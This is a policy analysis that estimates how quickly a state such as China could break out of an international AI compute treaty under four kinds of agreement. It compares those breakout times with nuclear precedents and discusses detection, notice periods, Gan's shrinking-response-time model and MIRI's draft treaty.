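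North Korea's own record is a poor guide to the minimum time its engineers needed, because the government chose when to test. It announced in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons but did not test one until October 2006, almost four years after the letter. The explosion was below one kiloton, and most outside experts considered it a partial failure. The weak result suggests that North Korea had enough plutonium for a weapon before it could build a reliable one.

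Turning finished wafers into usable compute takes far more work than turning plutonium into a bomb. A small team can handle the few kilograms of plutonium in one bomb and can reuse a design that works. To make enough 910Cs to match 160,000 H100s, factories would have to join about 406,000 dies to 1.6 million memory stacks, and technicians would have to install some 25,000 eight-chip servers. However, the state could use the first few thousand chips while it made the rest, whereas a quarter of a bomb's plutonium would not produce a smaller nuclear explosion.

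## Breakout times worked out under four kinds of agreement

The amount of material needed for a nuclear breakout depends on physics, so it is much the same for every country and changes little over time. For planning, the IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and a beginner today would need a similar amount.

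The amount of compute a state needs for breakout isn't fixed. It depends on the state's algorithms, which keep improving, and on how much compute its rivals have, which usually keeps growing. We therefore have to choose a target before calculating breakout time. Three very different targets are useful here: a single banned training run, a large cluster, and as many chips as the leading rival has.

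### Fixed and moving targets

The banned run uses 10²⁴ operations, the limit Scher and colleagues propose. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 989 trillion at half speed, so 10,000 of them do about 9.9 × 10¹⁸ per second. At that rate, the run would take 101,000 seconds, or 28 hours. A thousand H100s would need 12 days, and a hundred would need about four months.

Exceeding this limit would break the treaty but might not give the state much. DeepSeek-V3, an openly released Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. They set the limit low to leave a margin for better algorithms. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would match one of 10²⁶ in a little over four years. A single discovery could use up much of the margin at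 once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

A state could also start from an existing model. The draft sets a lower limit, 10²³ operations, on further training of such models, and 10,000 H100s would reach it in under three hours.

With the second target, 100,000 H100-equivalents, a state could perform about 8.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at the same efficiency, or 850 times the banned level.

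The compute needed to match a rival changes over time. For China, the rival is the United States, which had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A low value for parity would be the roughly 5 million that Google owned, since one company might lead a race. A high value would be about 27 million, which Epoch AI estimates an American national project could pool.

A state may be able to reach parity in AI without having as many chips as its rivals. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts China's best models only about seven months behind America's, although China has roughly an eighth of the chips. Much of what American companies learn evidently reaches their competitors, but a state that had just broken a treaty might be less able to rely on this.

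### One formula for stock and production

The number of usable chips a state has t months after withdrawal is the stock it seizes plus everything its factories have delivered since:

C(t) = S + the sum, from month L to month t, of min(D, M, P) × e^(−km)

S is the seized stock and L is the month when the first new chips start running. D, M and P are the monthly supplies of processor dies, memory and packaging, each measured by how many H100-equivalents it could support. As in the earlier formulas, the smallest of the three sets the output in each month m, and machines fail at a rate of k per month.

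If Q is the smallest supply on the day of withdrawal, the new chips delivered by month t come to about

(Q / k) × (e^(−kL) − e^(−kt))

The table gives three values for each input, using China as the example. "Slow" and "fast" refer to the breakout.

| Input | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seized stock (H100-equivalents) | 1.4 million | 1.8 million | 2.7 million |
| Output per month (H100-equivalents) | 10,000 | 40,000 | 73,000 |
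| From blank wafer to packaged chip | 18 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| Servers and installation | 4 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| Restarting an idled line | 6 months | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Rebuilding a dismantled fab | 10 years | 6 years | 2 years |
| Machine failure rate per month (k) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The stock is the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, plus Epoch AI's low, median or high estimate of smuggling. These figures are already out of date. IFP estimates that the January 2026 US rule could permit exports of up to a million H200-class chips, which would raise the middle figure to 2.8 million if China imported them all. But some of the Chinese-owned chips are abroad, where Beijing could not seize them.

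The output figures come from dividing Epoch AI's 2026 forecast for Huawei by type of memory. Chips with Chinese HBM would provide about 10,000 H100-equivalents a month, and chips with ordinary memory would bring the total to about 40,000. Chips with stored or smuggled foreign HBM make up the rest of the 73,000. Even the fast figure is small by American standards, since IFP puts Chinese production of AI chips at 1 to 2 per cent of American production in 2026.

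The middle production time is SMIC's usual eight months with a proven design. The slow time allows for an untried design and a full test run, and the fast time is a guess at what a government could achieve by giving AI wafers priority in every queue. A fab working at TSMC's pace could have chips running in about five months, half the middle figure for China.

The failure rates range from what we would expect with good independent maintenance to what we would expect with a severe shortage of parts. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that gaps in American controls still let Chinese fabs maintain restricted tools, which makes the slow case, a severe shortage, less likely today. The formula applies one failure rate to every stage because China's memory makers also use foreign machines. It ignores wear on the finished chips, which would matter over several years but not over one.

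For the dismantled fab, the fast case is roughly the time Renesas needed to refit an empty building at Kofu with machines from the open market. The middle case adds two years of process development to a four-year construction project. The slow case is Scher and colleagues' guess of a decade or more. If toolmakers had closed along with the fabs, the fast case would be impossible.

### Four agreements compared

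Under the first agreement, fabs keep making AI chips, which inspectors track. Under the second, fabs run but make no AI chips. Under the third, all advanced lines sit idle, and under the fourth, AI chips are destroyed and the fabs dismantled. Existing chips stay in monitored data centres under the first three.

As an example, take a phone-chip line under the second agreement, with the middle inputs. New chips start work after ten months, when about 61 per cent of the machines are still running. The formula then becomes

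800,000 × (0.607 − e^(−0.05t)) = 100,000

which gives t = 14.6 months. The results table gives the middle estimate first and the range from fast to slow in brackets. The single run begins as soon as enough new chips have arrived to make starting worthwhile.

| Agreement and source of chips | One 10²⁴ run | 100,000 H100-equivalents | Parity with 14 million | Nuclear interval for comparison | Assumption that matters most |
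|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three agreements, seized chips | Days | Days | Not reached | First 8 kg of plutonium from stored rods: 12 to 14 weeks | Whether the chips are locked |
| Monitored production, new chips | 6 days (4 to 12) | 3 months (1½ to never) | Never | Iran, from announcing 60 per cent to producing it: 4 days | Memory supply |
| No AI chips, new chips | 10 months (6 to 23) | 15 months (8 to never) | Never | Plutonium from fresh fuel: about 2 years | Production time for one run; memory for 100,000 |
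| Idled lines, new chips | 12 months (7 to 30) | 17 months (8 to never) | Never | Yongbyon reactor restart: 8 or 11 weeks; new plutonium: about 2½ years | Production time for one run; memory for 100,000 |
| Chips destroyed, hidden chips | Hours to days | Only if over 100,000 stayed hidden | Depends on what the rival hid | None | How many chips inspectors missed |
| Fabs dismantled, new chips | 7 years (2½ to 10 or more) | 7 years (2½ to 11 or more) | Depends on what the rival rebuilds | None | Time to rebuild |

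The first row is the compute breakout time for three of the four agreements. If the installed chips stay in the country and nobody has locked them, the state reaches the first two targets before its fabs matter. The treaty could slow this down a little. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors restrict the connections between chips, because training needs much faster links than running a finished model does. Technicians might then need weeks to replace the cables before a large training run.

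The other rows matter when the stock is locked or gone. The choice between the first two agreements then makes a large difference, because a line that already makes AI chips holds eight months of unfinished wafers. Idling the lines as well adds only about two months to the middle estimate.

The "never" result comes from combining every slow assumption. With an output of 10,000 a month and machines failing at the fast rate, total production under the first agreement would approach 100,000 without reaching it. Under the second it would stop at about 11,000, and under the third at about 6,000. A state would be unlucky to face all these problems together, so changing one input at a time is more informative. The next table does this for the target of 100,000 new H100-equivalents, with the other inputs at their middle values.

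| Input changed | Monitored production | No AI chips | Idled lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 months | 15 months | 17 months |
| Monthly output, 73,000 to 10,000 | 1.4 to 14 months | 12 to 45 months | 14 to 55 months |
| Wait for the first chips, fast to slow | No wait | 10 to 31 months | 10 to 42 months |
| Machine failure, slow to fast | 2.6 to 2.9 months | 13 to 21 months | 15 to 27 months |

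Output, which depends mostly on memory, has the widest range in every column. The time it takes to restart an idled fab, the closest parallel here to a reactor restart, affects the breakout time much less. Raising that restart time alone from two weeks to six months lengthens the breakout time from 15 to 23 months.

China cannot reach parity through production alone. In the middle case, the gap is about 12 million H100-equivalents, which would take 25 years to close at 40,000 a month even if no machine ever failed. Only the fast case reaches even the low target of 5 million, taking about four years if Google buys nothing in the meantime. The United States probably added about 9 million in 2025 alone.

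A treaty that destroyed everyone's chips would change what parity means. No state would have a large stock left, so the first few thousand chips from a rebuilt fab might put a state ahead.

### When the other side's clock starts

Other countries can use breakout time to respond only once they notice that a breakout has begun. North Korea gave clear signs, including cut seals and a plume over Yongbyon. Its staff could not have unloaded the spent-fuel pond undetected while inspectors were visiting.

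A phone-chip fab that switches to AI chips looks the same from outside. It uses about as much power and water as before, the same staff come to work, and the same number of wafers go in. The only change is that staff load different masks and software into machines that are already running.

A switch to AI chips is much easier to spot from inside the fab. A wafer of phone processors carries several times as many dies as a wafer of AI processors, so an inspector could tell them apart by looking. Scher and colleagues add that finished AI chips are recognizable by their memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. But inspectors would need access to the production line or the packaging plant, and the draft would allow monitoring to end at a fab that had stopped making AI chips.

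Suppose a state secretly ran AI wafers for one production cycle before it withdrew from the agreement. Foreign engineers would have kept servicing the machines during that cycle, and packaged chips would be ready on the day of withdrawal. With the middle inputs, the state would have 100,000 H100-equivalents five months later. It would still do the same total work, but the other side would have five months of warning instead of the 15 it expected.

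The diversion would have to stay secret for eight months. Workers might report it, and the draft offers them asylum. Phone makers would notice missing processors if the fab diverted many wafers, and large purchases of HBM would be hard to explain in a country that made no AI chips. A small diversion would leave fewer of these traces.

If one country became suspicious, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The draft gives the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself, and inspectors must get access to a site within 24 hours of an order. The whole process could take about a week. But the order needs a consensus of the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own fabs. Blocking an inspection would also be a warning sign, though a more ambiguous one than a broken seal.

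The better argument for idling lines is that it makes a breakout easier to detect. It adds only a couple of months to the breakout time, but if an idle fab starts drawing full power and receiving wafers, that is hard to explain innocently, whereas a running phone fab does both in normal operation. Dismantling makes detection easier still, because a breakout would then require building a new fab, which satellites could watch for years.

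A notice period is also supposed to provide warning, but it restricts the members that comply. Finke recommends four months, compared with twelve in Scher and colleagues' draft. He considers a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a run at the limit and begins building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members need to be free to respond by then. Finke notes that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site would take twelve months, and that four months would be shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements.

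A four-month notice period is shorter than the wait for new AI chips under any agreement that has stopped their production. For installed chips, however, the notice may be the only warning, and a state that plans to cheat has no reason to give it.

### Gan's model of shrinking response time

The time available to respond may also change while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader must discover this and restart its own programme before the follower catches up.

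At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months, twice the original lead. This is because Gan assumes that about 81 per cent of the follower's progress initially comes from ideas that spread from the leader, so the follower slows down as the gap closes and there is less left to copy.

During the pause, however, both countries keep adding compute, which Gan assumes doubles every six months. A follower that cheats later therefore has more chips to use. The response time falls to 8.61 months after a year of full compliance and to 5.74 months after two years, although the follower's AI is as far behind as on the first day.

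Gan then asks when monitoring would become too expensive for the two countries to accept. Each outcome gets a score for a country: 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out without an answer, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other races. A country that cheats and gets caught in time ends up in a race. If p is the chance of being caught in time, complying is at least as good as cheating when

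2.5 ≥ 3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p

so p has to be at least 32 per cent. This is enough for deterrence but not for safety, since a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

The shorter the response time, the faster inspectors must find violations to reach 32 per cent. In the model, the required rate is 0.383 divided by the response time in months, and the burden on each country is 27 times that rate. The burden is 0.86 at the start, below the 1.5 that each country gains by avoiding a race. After two years it is 1.80, and neither country would accept it. The burden equals the gain 18.9 months into the pause, when the response time is 6.89 months.

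| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both countries would accept the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Response takes one month to organise | 14.8 |
| Response takes two months to organise | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never acceptable |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
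| Follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never acceptable |

The shrinking follows from the assumption that compute grows, but the dates depend on scores that Gan chose for illustration and on what counts as losing. In Gan's example, the leader loses when the follower passes the leader's frozen AI, yet in the same simulation a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause still reaches the final milestone first. A country that cared only about finishing first would have less to fear from cheating.

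The model is also sensitive to how dangerous a race would be. In its main example, a race has a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the chance is 80 per cent, as in Gan's simulation, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart would not be credible at first. Safety research during the pause would make a race less dangerous, and the agreement would become workable only between about months 6 and 10.

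Even so, the breakout table leaves out a drawback of letting fabs run. In Gan's model, the response time falls as compute grows. Gan's pause resembles the first of the four agreements, in which production continues under monitoring. If no new chips arrived, compute would stop growing and the response time would stay constant. A cap on production would slow the decline. The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, which on these assumptions would need a halt or cap on production, or much cheaper monitoring, to last.

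### Why MIRI would not destroy the chips

Scher and colleagues accept that destroying chips would lengthen breakout time if algorithms did not improve, because learning to make new chips is slow and hard to hide. With inspection available, they do not think the extra time is clearly worth losing every permitted use of AI.

Their draft relies on a quick response instead. Gathering chips into declared sites makes them easier to watch and disable. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, Article XII would let members use sabotage, seizure or, as a last resort, military strikes. The commentary also mentions placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it if its owner withdrew.

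A quick response could not stop a single banned run, because 10,000 H100s would finish it in 28 hours, before the accused state had to acknowledge a complaint. The argument therefore depends on superintelligence needing far more compute than the treaty limit, so that a state would still be working towards it when the others acted. That was plausible with the algorithms of 2025, but nobody knows how much compute would be enough. This is also why the draft restricts research as well as chips.

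Destroying chips works only if inspectors find nearly all of them. Astral Codex Ten cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent. If China kept the remaining 1.5 per cent of the middle stock, it would have about 27,000 H100-equivalents and could finish a banned run in ten hours.

The estimate may be optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten report that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips worldwide have no publicly known owner, though governments could demand records that researchers cannot see. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other kinds of enforcement as violations require less compute. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find sites with 1,000 chips, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

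Hidden chips would also give a violator a bigger advantage once the other chips had been destroyed. If the United States still had its 14 million H100-equivalents, it could respond to a violation involving 27,000 hidden ones with a project hundreds of times larger. If it had destroyed its chips, it could not respond on a comparable scale until it rebuilt a fab. The hidden chips would wear out in the meantime, so the danger would be greatest in the first few years.
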